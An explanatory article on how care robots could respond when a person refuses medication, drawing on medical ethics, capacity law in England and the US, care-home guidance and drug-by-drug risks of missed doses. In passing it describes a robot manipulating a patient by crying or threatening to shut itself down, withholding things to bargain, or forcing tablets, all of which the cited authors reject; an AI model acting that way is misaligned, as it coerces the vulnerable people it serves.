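# Care robots and refused medication: when to respect the refusal, when to press, and when to report it to a human supervisor

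## What can a care robot do when someone refuses a medicine?

A care robot helps an old, ill or disabled person with daily life, at home or in a care facility. Many remind people to take their medicine, and some also fetch it or hand it out. What the robot should do when someone refuses is partly a question for medical ethics, which has long dealt with patients who turn down treatment. It is also a question for machine ethics, which studies how to build ethical considerations into how machines behave.

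Suppose a robot brings a blood-pressure tablet and a glass of water to a woman of 78 who lives alone. She is lucid, she knows what the tablet is for, and she refuses it. Nobody doubts her capacity, which is her ability, as judged by clinicians and the law, to make a particular decision at a particular time. A nurse could ask what was wrong, look at her swollen ankles and ring the doctor. The robot has fewer options, and its designers had to choose among them before anyone knew why she would refuse.

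Machines now in use can each handle part of this situation. ElliQ, a tabletop talking companion that starts conversations, is in thousands of American homes and gives medication reminders, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026). UTMB is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with it for about eight weeks. Reminders can also come by phone, without a robot. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) describes a bot that calls tens of thousands of older people every day and reminds them to take their medicines.

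Automatic dispensers store pills and release them on schedule. *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious Mental Illness* describes Medherent, a small vending machine on the wall of a person's home. UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) announces a trial of another home device, for people with cognitive impairment.

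Mobile robots are rarer. For *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, O'Brien (2026) visited a couple in New Hampshire who live with a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that costs nearly $30,000. It reminds the husband, who has dementia, to eat, drink and take his medicine. The typical version has a gripper that can fetch a water bottle. O'Brien adds that humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes.

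Medication robots are appealing partly because they save staff time. *Effect of robot for medication management*, a controlled trial in older people's home care, found that they reduced the working time of home care professionals. But if a robot replaces a nurse's visit, a refusal is more likely to happen when no one else is in the room.

### From accepting to force

Ordered roughly from the mildest to the most intrusive, the robot's possible responses are these:

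1. Accept. The robot takes the tablet away and does not raise the matter again.
2. Record. It also enters the refusal in a log, which a nurse may read on Thursday.
3. Remind again. It comes back at half past nine.
4. Give reasons. It explains what the tablet does, or asks what is bothering her.
5. Report. It sends a message that tells a supervisor of the refusal and asks for attention. The supervisor is the nurse, doctor, care worker or relative who receives the robot's reports; some papers say "overseer".
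6. Withhold something. It refuses to bring a drink, say, or keeps a drawer locked.
7. Use force. It holds her, or puts the tablet in her mouth.

The order is only rough. A discreet message to a daughter may bother one person less than a sixth reminder before lunch, but someone else would hate the message more than anything on the list except force.

To make a robot choose between such responses, designers have to give them numbers. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) does this for a simulated robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The software scores each action for how well it respects the resident's autonomy. Following the resident's instructions scores highest. Recording a missed dose still scores above zero, on the assumption that the resident meant to miss it. Each follow-up after the first reminder scores lower than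 the one before. Reporting immediately to a care worker scores as low as disobeying the resident outright, and physical restraint scores lowest, although the scenario never offers the robot that option. The designers set these scores by their own judgement, without asking residents how a report feels.

The same simulation shows how recording a refusal differs from reporting it. An off-site care worker reads the robot's log several times a week, so a human learns of a recorded refusal only days later. That delay hardly matters for a vitamin tablet, but if missing a dose can cause harm by the evening, logging the refusal is little better than doing nothing.

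In *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, Wilson imagines a distressed woman, Patty, who does not want her medicine, and her robot, SAM. SAM could exploit Patty's attachment to it by crying or threatening to shut itself down unless she takes the dose, but Wilson rules this out as manipulation. SAM could also try to reason with her, or encourage her to voice her worries and listen patiently. Wilson concedes that listening probably won't get Patty to take the tablet on time, but it may build trust that makes the next conversation go better. If SAM administers the medicine while Patty resists, the act could be battery, the legal term for unlawful physical contact.

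Withholding something the patient wants is the least obvious option. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson discuss a version of this in which a patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Suppose the doctor has told the robot to make contact if the patient starts drinking heavily, because that would be a sign of depression or because alcohol would interact dangerously with the patient's drugs. The Andersons argue that the robot should then contact the doctor and not pour the wine. In this case the wine itself is the danger. Holding back a harmless glass of wine or the television remote until a patient swallows her tablet is different, because it pressures her by bargaining with things that don't affect her safety.

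Present machines can manage the first five responses between them. Companions can talk and remind. Dispensers can log a dose and alert someone. The RxPense dispenser in *Usability of an automated medication dispensation device and adherence dashboard* texts or e-mails caregivers when a user misses a dose. It also withholds medicines in a limited sense by keeping them locked inside, but it does this so that people take the right pills at the right time, not to punish a refusal. The Stretch gripper comes closest to force, since it can hold out a bottle while a person drinks through a straw, but the person still has to drink. The current dispute is therefore mostly about pressing (more reminders, more persuasion) and reporting. Force raises more serious questions, but nobody has to settle them before programming a machine that talks and sends texts.

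### Refusals and their look-alikes

A refusal is an expressed decision not to take a dose. A tablet can also go untaken for several other reasons, and the right response to each is different.

Reminding someone who has forgotten to take a tablet helps them without interfering with a choice, because they haven't made one. The husband in New Hampshire told O'Brien that he cannot remember to wash his face, and that the robot's prompts "set me free almost".

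Postponing a medicine is different from refusing it. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, the resident can snooze a reminder. A second reminder then does what the resident asked, whereas after a plain "no" it is pressure. Software that uses one timer for both fails to distinguish a postponement from a refusal.

Silence is more worrying because the woman may be asleep, in the garden, or lying on the bathroom floor. Finding out whether she is all right is urgent, and endless reminders or a lecture on blood pressure won't help. The robot can message a supervisor to check on her without overruling any decision about the medicine, since she hasn't expressed one.

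Some people say yes to a reminder but don't take the medicine. This is the central problem in Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, where the resident snoozes the reminder once, then acknowledges it, and the robot detects that the medicine is still there. One of the robot's built-in rules calls for a report then, while the autonomy score is based on the assumption that the resident intended to skip the dose. That assumption may be wrong. A person who says yes to a robot may be hiding a refusal, but may also have put the tablet down to answer the telephone. A plain question ("I see the tablet is still here, did you want to leave it?") would often settle the matter with less trouble than a report.

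Some makers try to close this gap with cameras. *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* (Basapur et al., 2026) tested a dispenser that recognises the user's face and films them taking the pill. All 35 pairs of patient and caregiver got it to dispense, but they only acted out the swallowing, with vitamin C, in a clinic. The test shows that people with mild impairment can operate such a device, but it gives no evidence about how well the device works with someone who does not want the drug and knows where the camera is.

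Finally, what looks like a refusal may be a disagreement about the facts. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) showed people videos of a household robot that announces that it is 4 PM and time for the medicine, while the user remembers the dose as due at 5 PM. If that user says "Not now", they mean that the robot has the wrong time, and they might be right. The sensible response is to check the prescription, because persuading the user to take the tablet at once could be harmful.

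Missed-dose alerts like those from Medherent and RxPense leave out most of these differences because they show that a dose was missed but not why. One caregiver in Basapur and colleagues' study asked for "something that tells me if they didn't take it". That is a reasonable request, but a supervisor also needs to know the reason to decide whether to visit, phone, or leave a competent adult alone.

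### The duties that collide

The question entered robotics largely through the Andersons, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut and a computer scientist at the University of Hartford. They took the case from medical ethics, and Ramanayake and Nallur trace it to the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Around 2010 the Andersons programmed Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid from the French company Aldebaran, to find a patient, bring a medicine, remind the patient to take it and e-mail an overseer when necessary. According to AZoRobotics, the robot would back off if the patient refused a painkiller, but might insist or report the refusal if the patient could not do without the drug. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle, which a learning program had drawn from cases people had already judged.

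*Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' 2010 article for Scientific American, assumes a competent adult patient and describes a conflict between three duties. These duties come from medical ethics, and writers on care robots still use them. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three, plus justice and explicability, to help sort 248 publications.

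Respect for autonomy is the duty not to interfere with a person's informed and voluntary decisions. If the woman in the kitchen knows what her tablet does and freely refuses it, this duty is a reason for the robot to drop the matter. On the Andersons' account, a robot can violate the duty without touching anyone, by reminding too often or notifying the overseer too soon.

Beneficence is the duty to promote a person's welfare. A robot acts on it when it brings a painkiller to someone with a sore hip.

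Nonmaleficence usually means the duty not to cause harm, which a robot would breach by handing out a double dose. The Andersons extend it to harm that the robot could have prevented. In their example, a distressed resident asks the robot to fetch a nurse, and the robot would violate nonmaleficence by ignoring the request. A robot that accepts the refusal of a heart drug has harmed nobody under the usual definition, but under the broader one it may have failed in a duty by doing nothing more, which makes the case for a report much stronger.

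All three are prima facie duties, meaning that each binds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in the case at hand. The Scottish philosopher David Ross set out the idea in 1930. In the Andersons' example, people should generally keep their promises, but someone who could prevent great harm by breaking a trivial promise should break it. Ross's theory has no rule for deciding which duty wins, as Susan Anderson pointed out in UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010). A programmer therefore has to specify how the robot will decide, where a person could get by on judgement.

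Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) mentions people in an earlier study who wanted a robot to interfere in this way, as a neutral third party with the authority to make someone do what they did not wish to do, such as taking their medication. Some imagined it speaking in the doctor's voice. Whether such paternalism is wrong depends largely on the person's capacity and on what the missed dose would do. Pressing someone to take tuberculosis drugs so that the neighbours stay well is also interference, but it is not paternalistic.

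### What "override" means

The literature uses "override" in at least three senses, which are easy to confuse. In the Andersons' article, one duty overrides another. Their imagined robot leaves its charging corner once its batteries are full, because its duty to do good then overrides its duty to maintain itself. This doesn't go against anyone's wishes. Ramanayake and Nallur write about overriding rules. Their robot may set aside one of its programmed instructions when a stored expert opinion and its settings both support doing so. This can benefit the resident, for instance if the robot leaves the resident alone instead of following a rule that requires a report.

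A robot overrides a person's refusal when it does anything other than accept the refusal as final. Overriding ranges from one more reminder, through persuasion and reporting, to force. Recording the refusal does not count, as long as the refusal still stands. The definition is deliberately wide because even a polite second reminder after a clear "no" reopens a decision the person thought she had made. But "the robot may override her" is too vague to argue about until someone says how, because a person can, without contradiction, accept a reminder at half past nine and object to an email to her daughter.

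## When may a human carer override a refusal?

Nurses, care workers and relatives have long dealt with refused medication, so it is fair to hold a care robot to the standard they work under. That standard depends first on whether the person has the capacity to make the decision. If she does, she may refuse any medicine, even one that would save her life. If she doesn't, other people have to decide what to do, and they must still take her refusal into account.

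*Examining ethical dilemmas that occur in everyday practice* (Forrow, 2008) discusses a difficult real case. The patient is 78 and has high blood pressure, diabetes and early Alzheimer's disease. Her kidneys are failing, and the fluid her body cannot clear is straining her heart. Doctors have explained at length why she needs dialysis. She says she wants to live but doesn't believe she needs it. Her children plead with the doctor to force her.

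### Informed refusal and the four abilities

Informed refusal requires the same conditions as informed consent. The person must know what the treatment is for and what may happen without it, be able to make the decision, and be free from force and deception. The federal *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), give residents of American nursing homes the right to be told in advance about the risks, benefits and alternatives of the care on offer. If a resident refuses a tablet without knowing what it does, a carer should explain it to her, but her lack of knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to give it to her against her will.

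To judge capacity, clinicians commonly look at four abilities, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988. For a blood-pressure tablet they would look like this:

- Understanding: she can explain in her own words that the tablet lowers her blood pressure and that high blood pressure can cause a stroke.
- Appreciation: she accepts that this is true of her, and not just of patients in general.
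- Reasoning: she can compare her options in the light of what she cares about, such as feeling dizzy every morning against a smaller chance of a stroke.
- Expressing a choice: she can give an answer, and it stays the same long enough for someone to act on it.

Forrow's patient may well have understood the explanation. Her trouble seems to be with appreciation, which is the hardest of the four to judge because disbelieving a doctor is not a symptom. If a hospital had once mixed up her blood samples, her doubt would be sensible. An assessor has to ask why she doesn't believe the explanation and consider her answer.

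The law in England and Wales divides the abilities slightly differently. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person cannot make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision by any means. Appreciation is not on that list, so an English assessor would have to ask whether the woman's disbelief stops her from using or weighing what the doctors told her. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call the section 3 test "functional", meaning that it looks at the decision-making process.

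The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires that the inability to decide come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Carers must start by presuming that the person has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help them decide, such as using simpler words, a picture or a hearing aid, before concluding that they cannot. Nobody may infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision, old age or assumptions about a diagnosis.

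### One decision at one time

Capacity can vary with the decision and the time, as Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity, explains.

A man with mild dementia refuses a laxative at ten in the morning. He knows what it is for, knows he may be constipated without it, and would rather eat prunes, so his refusal is valid. The same man might not be able to decide whether to stop a blood thinner, because he would have to weigh a risk of stroke against a risk of bleeding. By seven in the evening he is often confused, and he pushes the tablets away because he thinks he is in a hotel and the carer is a stranger, but he is back to his usual state the next morning.

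A carer who knows him would accept the refusal of the laxative and ask a clinician to talk to him about the blood thinner, preferably before lunch. The evening refusal needs more thought, because the Act requires anyone deciding on his behalf to consider whether he is likely to regain capacity, and when. If the medicine can wait until morning, the carer can ask him then.

He may also have forgotten by noon that he refused anything. This does not cancel the refusal, since the Act expressly allows for people who can retain the information only briefly. So a carer can't treat forgetfulness as permission to start again at every meal. For the same reason, a robot setting of "dementia: yes" would be almost useless for judging whether a particular refusal counts.

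### The sliding scale

People's ability to understand and reason varies, but a carer has to decide whether the refusal stands. In their 1989 book *Deciding for Others*, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the more dangerous the refusal, the stronger the evidence of capacity an assessor should require. Someone who turns down a vitamin needs to show very little understanding or reasoning, but a good deal more if she turns down the drug that keeps her heart in rhythm.

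Their reason is that an assessor can make two mistakes. She may let someone who cannot really decide come to harm, or she may take a decision away from someone who could have made it. The first mistake gets worse as the harm grows, so it makes sense to guard against it more carefully.

We can express this as a simple formula, though Buchanan and Brock didn't. Let *p* be the probability that the person has capacity, *H* the harm if carers honour a refusal by someone who lacks it, and *W* the wrong done if they overrule someone who has it. The expected harm of honouring the refusal is (1 − *p*)*H*, and the expected wrong of overruling it is *pW*. Honouring it is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *W*). This means the assessor has to be more than 50% sure that the person has capacity if the harm and the wrong are equally bad, and more than 90% sure if the harm is nine times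 as bad.

Nobody has a way to measure *W*, and much of the disagreement is about how large it is. For someone who thinks that no medical benefit can make up for overruling a capable adult, *W* is so large that the threshold drops towards zero and the scale hardly slides.

Buchanan and Brock accept the odd consequence that the same woman, on the same morning, can have the capacity to take a drug but not to refuse it. The bioethicist Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that this can't be right, because she has to understand the same facts whichever way she answers. The difference is whether the doctor likes her answer. She faces a test only if she disagrees, and the more strongly the doctor disapproves, the harder the test gets. On this objection, the scale lets carers find people incapable for disagreeing with them and present that as an assessment of capacity.

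Defenders of the scale have several replies. One is that some mistakes do more harm than others. If a confused woman agrees to a safe and useful tablet, little is lost, whereas her confused refusal might kill her. Another is that risk should affect how closely an assessor looks, but not what the assessor concludes. The assessor still has to name the ability that is missing and point to evidence for it, and the refusal itself is not evidence. It also helps to measure the danger by something other than the doctor's disapproval. Baylor College of Medicine's *Introduction to Major Ethical Appeals and to the Ethics Work-Up* (2026) assesses consequences by how serious, irreversible and probable they are. Baylor uses these criteria to gauge the duty to prevent harm, not to set a bar for capacity, but a defender of the scale could borrow them.

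These replies work less well on a ward than in theory. If refusing triggers an assessment, people who swallow whatever they are given will not be assessed, even though some of them have less capacity than the woman who argues. The scale does not prevent this bias.

The Mental Capacity Act does not explicitly set a higher standard of capacity for more serious decisions. A court decides any question about capacity on the balance of probabilities, so incapacity must be more likely than not, whether the medicine is trivial or vital. But the information a person has to understand includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. A person therefore has to understand more when refusing a medicine could lead to a stroke than when it could lead to a bad night.

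### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a distinction between soft and hard paternalism that helps clarify the dispute. Soft paternalism allows others to interfere only when a person's choice may not really be her own, because she is misinformed, under pressure or unable to decide, or when they need to step in briefly to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows them to overrule an informed, voluntary choice by someone capable of making it, because they think it is bad for her. John Stuart Mill's example of the soft kind is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A passer-by may grab him if there is no time to warn him, but once he knows the bridge is unsafe, it is up to him whether to cross.

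A carer who asks "You know this is the heart tablet, not the vitamin?" is checking that the man understands what he is refusing. Crushing the tablet into a capable woman's jam is hard paternalism, because it overrides a choice she is competent to make. Critics of the sliding scale, which requires more capacity for riskier decisions, worry that it lets carers present this kind of override as a check on understanding. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, writing in 1990, thought that doctors who want to overrule a seriously irrational decision should defend doing so openly, without declaring the patient incompetent to justify it.

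A patient can be grateful for the outcome of a treatment without consenting to it, as one man's case shows. Hard paternalists often argue that the patient will be grateful later, and the bioethicist Arthur Derse discusses a well-known test of this argument in *What should you do when a patient refuses lifesaving treatment?*, an interview for the Association of American Medical Colleges. Dax Cowart, badly burned and blinded, wanted his treatment to stop, but doctors continued it against his wishes. He later went to law school and married. When asked about the treatment, he essentially answered that he was glad to be alive and that the doctors should have stopped. Derse holds that doctors have to respect the decision of a patient who is able to make one.

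After a finding of incapacity, someone else still has to decide whether to treat the patient. They usually do this by substituted judgment, which means asking what she would choose, given her known beliefs and values. If nobody knows enough about those, the decision-maker considers her best interests instead. Forrow points out that people often put the question badly. The guardian should ask whether the woman would want doctors to go ahead with dialysis even while she was refusing it, not just whether she would want it if she were competent. Many people who would accept a treatment when in good health might not want it imposed on them when they are frightened and confused.

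Overriding a refusal can also be impractical. Forrow doubts that any team could safely carry out long-term dialysis on someone who resists it, and a daily tablet poses a milder version of the same problem. In Forrow's experience, pressure "usually just stiffens resistance". The family was advised to take the patient's hesitations seriously and hope that encouragement would persuade her. Encouragement failed at first, and she went home. She was soon badly short of breath, and six months later she was still agreeing to dialysis from time to time.

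### The rules in England and Wales

The Mental Capacity Act protects carers from liability for treating someone without consent if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity for the decision and that the treatment is in the person's best interests, taking account of the person's past and present wishes. They must first take reasonable steps to find out whether the person lacks capacity. The protection doesn't cover negligence. If carers use force, threaten it or restrict the person's movement, they must also reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. Patients detained under the Mental Health Act come under separate rules.

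For everyday refusals, most of the detail comes from guidance. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises health and care services in England. Its guideline on medicines in care homes lists the "resident's right to refuse" among the basic checks for giving any medicine, alongside the right dose and the right time. Staff should record the circumstances of a refusal and the resident's reason, if she will give one, unless there is already an agreed plan for her refusals. They should tell the prescriber about an ongoing refusal "if the resident agrees".

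That condition matters to anyone designing a robot because it gives a capable resident a say in whether her refusal is reported, as well as in whether she takes the tablet. She may not object to her doctor knowing, but the guideline does not give staff general permission to tell her daughter.

NICE's home-care guideline advises care workers to consider waiting a short while before offering the medicine again, and to ask about possible reasons for the refusal, such as pain or discomfort. Care workers record whether the person took or declined each medicine each time, and they report a refusal to their employer. One more offer, after a pause and a question, is therefore ordinary good practice, but the guideline doesn't suggest offering the medicine six times.

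### The rules in the United States

Federal rules give nursing home residents the right to refuse treatment and to make their own choices without coercion or reprisal from the facility. If a court has found a resident incompetent, her representative exercises her rights to the extent the court thinks necessary, but must still consider her wishes. The *State Operations Manual*, which guides federal inspections, adds that such a resident must be kept informed and consulted about her preferences as far as practicable.

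The federal rules also require a home to consult the resident's physician immediately if her condition changes significantly or her treatment needs a significant change. A single refused dose is not a listed trigger, but if she refuses her heart tablets for a week and becomes breathless, that clearly counts as a significant change in her condition.

State rules give the details for other kinds of home. The Washington Administrative Code's *Medication refusal* (2013) covers assisted living, and its *Medication refusal* (2014) covers refused antipsychotics in homes for people with complex behavioural needs. The Pennsylvania Code's *55 Pa. Code § 2600.187* covers personal care homes, and another rule in that code covers disability services.

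| Setting | What staff record | Whom they tell | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, England: NICE | Circumstances, and the reason if the resident gives one | Prescriber and pharmacy, about ongoing refusal, if the resident agrees | No fixed time |
| Home care, England: NICE | Each medicine taken or declined, every time | The care provider | No fixed time |
| Assisted living, Washington: Washington Administrative Code | Time, date and medicine | Physician, unless a qualified member of staff evaluates the refusal | No fixed time |
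| Antipsychotics, Washington: Washington Administrative Code | Time, date and medicine | Physician and state case manager | 8 hours and 24 hours, after two or three attempts |
| Personal care home, Pennsylvania: Pennsylvania Code | Refusal, in two records | Prescriber | 24 hours, unless the prescriber instructs otherwise |
| Disability services, Pennsylvania: Pennsylvania Code | Refusal, in the medication record | Prescriber, as the prescriber directs or if there is harm | As the prescriber directs |

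The American state rules are stricter about telling a doctor, and they apply whether or not the resident agrees. But reporting a refusal does not give anyone permission to override it. Washington's rules put "respect the resident's right" before the telephone call to the physician.

Pennsylvania also separates a refusal from a mistake. Pennsylvania Code's *Medication errors* requires staff who fail to give a dose to immediately tell the resident, the prescriber and a person the resident has designated, who might be a relative. The rule on refusals mentions only the prescriber. A robot that logs both as a "missed dose" could therefore disclose a resident's private decision to someone with no right to know about it.

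The rules also depend on how much the resident manages for herself. WHCA's *Medication service levels* (2022), from Washington's trade body for care homes, explains that assisted living staff need not document refusals by independent residents or check whether those residents have taken their medicines. In the state's smaller adult family homes, Washington Administrative Code's *Medication refusal* requires a home that becomes aware of such a refusal to notify the resident's practitioner, unless a nurse or other health professional there can judge its impact. A robot that watches every dose would make the home aware of refusals that nobody would otherwise have noticed, and the home could then have to report them.

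### Advance decisions, relatives and emergencies

An advance decision is a refusal that someone makes while she has capacity, to apply if she later loses it. The protection that English law gives to carers doesn't let them ignore an advance decision. American nursing homes must tell residents about their right to refuse treatment and to write an advance directive, the broader American equivalent. Carers can use either document to answer a question that nobody present could otherwise answer, if they know it exists.

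Relatives often have less power than they suppose. In England and Wales, a daughter may hold a lasting power of attorney, a document in which her mother authorises her to make decisions. For medical treatment, it takes effect only when the mother lacks capacity for the decision, or the daughter reasonably believes she does. If the mother has capacity, the daughter has no authority to have the robot press her until she gives in. The power covers life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly provides for it.

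Emergencies leave less time for all this, but they don't remove a capable person's right to refuse. If she lacks capacity, carers in England can act on a reasonable belief about her best interests. If an attorney's decision conflicts with what the carers propose, they may still give life-sustaining treatment or act to prevent a serious deterioration while a court ruling is sought.

When there is time, people can debate the decision. AMDA's *Starting & Maintaining a Long Term Care Ethics Committee*, a toolkit from the American association for long-term care medicine, describes committees that advise and mediate but rarely impose decisions. It notes that a resident doesn't need to be legally competent to contribute usefully.

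### Hiding medicine in food

Covert medication means giving someone a medicine in disguise, usually in food or drink, without her knowledge. It tempts tired carers because it overrides a refusal without an argument, so the rules are narrow. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care services in England, says covert medication is only likely to be appropriate if the person actively refuses the medicine, an assessment has found that she can't understand the consequences of refusing, and the medicine is essential to her health and wellbeing. Staff must first have tried every less restrictive option, including finding out why she refuses.

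No one may make the decision alone. Care staff, the prescriber, a pharmacist and someone who can speak for the resident should meet to decide whether it is in her best interests. NICE's *Quality statement 6* suggests a relative, a friend or an independent advocate for that last role, depending on her earlier wishes. The prescriber should also review her medicines, as NICE's *A quick guide for care home managers and home care managers* advises, because stopping a drug or changing its form may make the plan unnecessary, for example if she is refusing a tablet because it is too big.

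The pharmacist is involved because crushing a tablet that should release its dose over 24 hours can deliver the whole amount at once and cause an overdose. The team must also decide separately for each medicine, decide again if a dose changes, and set dates for review. If the person's capacity comes and goes, staff may use the plan only while she lacks it, and must offer her the medicine honestly when she has capacity.

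North East Lincolnshire Council's *Guidance for Providers* (2025) adds that treatment without consent interferes with the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Such treatment may also be a sign that a home is depriving someone of liberty, which needs its own legal authority. The regulator, CQC, reported in *Medicines in health and adult social care* that providers giving medicines covertly did not always comply with the Mental Capacity Act.

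### Which steps need a qualified person

Most of what a care worker does after a refusal is clerical or nearly clerical. A robot could check that nobody has already given the dose, offer it, wait half an hour and offer it once more. It could ask whether anything is wrong, record the answer in the person's own words along with the time and the medicine, and notify the right person before an eight-hour or 24-hour deadline. It might do some of this more reliably than a carer with many other people to see.

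A robot can note that a man asked four times what day it was, but if it concluded from this that he lacked capacity, it would be doing a clinician's job without a clinician's training or accountability. NICE expects home care workers to pass on concerns about someone's capacity, which doesn't require them to assess it. A robot is even less suited to making decisions about best interests, restraint or covert medication. If carers have a lawful plan to give medication covertly, they shouldn't have the robot deliver the drink on its own, because it would have to determine whether the person had capacity at that moment.

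Judging what a missed dose will do to a particular patient also takes clinical knowledge. Under Washington's assisted living rule, staff don't have to call the physician if someone acting within their professional scope can evaluate the refusal. A robot has no professional scope, so in that setting it would have to message a human who has one by default.

Under the same rule, the prescriber can leave specific directions in advance, so that not every refusal requires a call. For the woman with the blood-pressure tablet, a doctor might direct the robot to offer it again after half an hour, record her reason, and tell the doctor if she refuses three days running. She could agree to those directions, or change them, before the robot brought her a tablet. The robot could then follow them without judging her capacity. The doctor would still be responsible for knowing whether three days is too long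 for that drug.

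## How much does the particular medicine matter?

Going three days without a vitamin tablet will hurt almost nobody, but going that long without insulin can kill someone with type 1 diabetes, whose pancreas doesn't make any. A robot that handles both needs to account for this difference in risk, and it can't infer the risk from the refusal, because people can refuse either one with the same "no, thank you."

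Criticality means how much harm a missed dose can do, how soon, and whether the harm is reversible. A designer could store it as a single setting, and some simulations use a three-level scale. Six separate entries would be more useful:

- Worst harm: the worst thing a missed dose could plausibly do to this person.
- Time to harm: how soon after the missed dose that could start.
- Reversibility: whether she would recover fully once she took the medicine again.
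- Doses already missed: whether this is her first refusal or her fifth in a row.
- Benefit lost: what the dose would have done for her, such as a night without pain.
- Harm from a late or double dose: what could go wrong if she changes her mind, or takes it twice.

The Andersons' robot already used amounts of harm and times as inputs. The last entry matters because a robot that keeps offering a tablet will sometimes succeed, and by then the tablet may no longer be safe to take. It is easy to leave out because it concerns what happens when she takes the medicine rather than when she refuses it.

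A prescriber or pharmacist has to answer these questions. PrescQIPP's *Care homes* (2017), guidance from a non-profit company that advises the NHS, tells staff to ask similar ones whenever a resident gets a new medicine. They are told to ask what happens if she misses one dose or several, how late she can take it, and whether to call the prescriber after one missed dose, after three, or after ten in a month.

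The leaflet in the box often doesn't help when a dose is missed. Albassam and Hughes (2020), in *What should patients do if they miss a dose?*, searched the leaflets and professional summaries for 1,501 British prescription medicines. They found no instructions about missed doses for 52% of the medicines, and specific instructions for only 9%.

A designer also can't work out how much a missed dose matters just from how fast the drug leaves the body. Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, has an average half-life of 50 days, so the amount in the body falls by only about 1.4% in a day without a tablet. Aspirin's half-life is two to three hours, which leaves less than 0.5% after a day, but its effect on clotting lasts for days because it permanently disables the blood platelets it reaches. Pharmacologists call drugs like these "forgiving", and Albassam and Hughes stress that forgiveness depends on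 what a drug does in the body as well as how long it stays there.

### How long a human has

When someone refuses a dose, harm could begin *T* hours after it was due, and after *L* hours it is too late to take the dose safely. If a supervisor needs *R* hours to read a message, reach the person and act, the robot should report the refusal no later than min(*T*, *L*) − *R* hours after the dose was due.

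Suppose a woman refuses an anti-seizure tablet at 8 a.m., she can safely take it up to six hours late, and a nurse needs two hours to get there. The robot should report the refusal by noon so that the nurse can arrive by 2 p.m. If a drug can be only 30 minutes late and the nearest care worker is 40 minutes away, a care worker called after the refusal would arrive too late, so someone has to arrange closer help in advance.

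Real deadlines are less exact than this, since the risk of a seizure doesn't jump at 2 p.m. The formula is still useful because it includes the supervisor's travel time, which can't be worked out from the drug's properties.

The table applies these ideas to five medicines. It is based mainly on the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Advising on missed or delayed doses of medicines*, NHS advice for clinicians. The last column gives rough response times for a stable adult, derived from that advice, and a prescriber might shorten any of them.

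| Medicine | One missed dose | Several missed doses | Taken late or twice | Time for a human to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol for mild pain | The pain continues | The pain continues and may need another treatment | Too much can damage the liver | No fixed deadline |
| Amlodipine for high blood pressure | Usually nothing she would notice | Blood pressure rises, and with it the long-term risk of stroke | A double dose can lower blood pressure too far | Days |
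| Levodopa for Parkinson's disease | She may be unable to walk, swallow or talk | Severe immobility, or a rare and dangerous withdrawal reaction | Doses too close together cause side effects | About 30 minutes |
| Twice-daily anti-seizure tablet for epilepsy | A seizure is possible but unlikely | A seizure becomes more likely | Skip it if more than six hours late | Up to six hours |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | High blood glucose, possibly ketoacidosis | Ketoacidosis, which can be fatal | Dangerously low blood glucose | Hours, or before the meal for a mealtime dose |

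Paracetamol shows why the entry for late and double doses matters. CQC's *Time sensitive medicines* lists it among medicines that need careful timing, but the danger is taking too much. Doses must be at least four hours apart, and an overdose can cause serious liver damage even in someone who feels well at first. If a man refuses his 9 a.m. dose and accepts it at 11:30 a.m., the robot must not offer the 1 p.m. dose until 3:30 p.m.

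When someone refuses a blood-pressure tablet, a care robot usually has time to talk with them. *Omission after admission*, a hospital study of missed medicines, gives amlodipine as an example of an omission that would not have harmed the patient, who was in hospital with a urinary infection. Some other blood-pressure drugs are riskier to miss. Suddenly stopping clonidine, for instance, can raise blood pressure sharply within a day or two, so "blood-pressure tablet" is too vague an entry for a robot's database.

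Levodopa, a Parkinson's drug, leaves the least time to respond to a refusal. The Specialist Pharmacy Service warns that even a 30-minute delay could be serious. Suddenly stopping Parkinson's drugs can also cause neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a rare reaction with fever, rigid muscles and confusion. If one dose is late, the later doses move too. Someone who usually takes levodopa at 8 am, noon, 4 pm and 8 pm, but takes the noon dose at 2 pm, should move the next two to 6 pm and 10 pm.

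Missing a dose of levodopa can also make it harder to take the next tablet or to explain what is wrong. A man who closes his mouth and says nothing may be refusing, or he may be unable to swallow or speak because his last dose has worn off. In the second case, a robot would be wrong to log a refusal, because his behaviour is a symptom rather than a decision.

Besides deadlines, the advice for epilepsy includes avoiding driving and water sports after a missed dose, and a carer might sensibly put off a bath. Restarting at the old dose after a long gap can also be wrong. Albassam and Hughes quote the instructions for perampanel, an anti-seizure drug, which say that after a gap of more than five half-lives (about three weeks for some patients), the patient should start again as if new to the drug. So when someone accepts medicine again after refusing it for a month, a robot shouldn't hand over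 the old dose.

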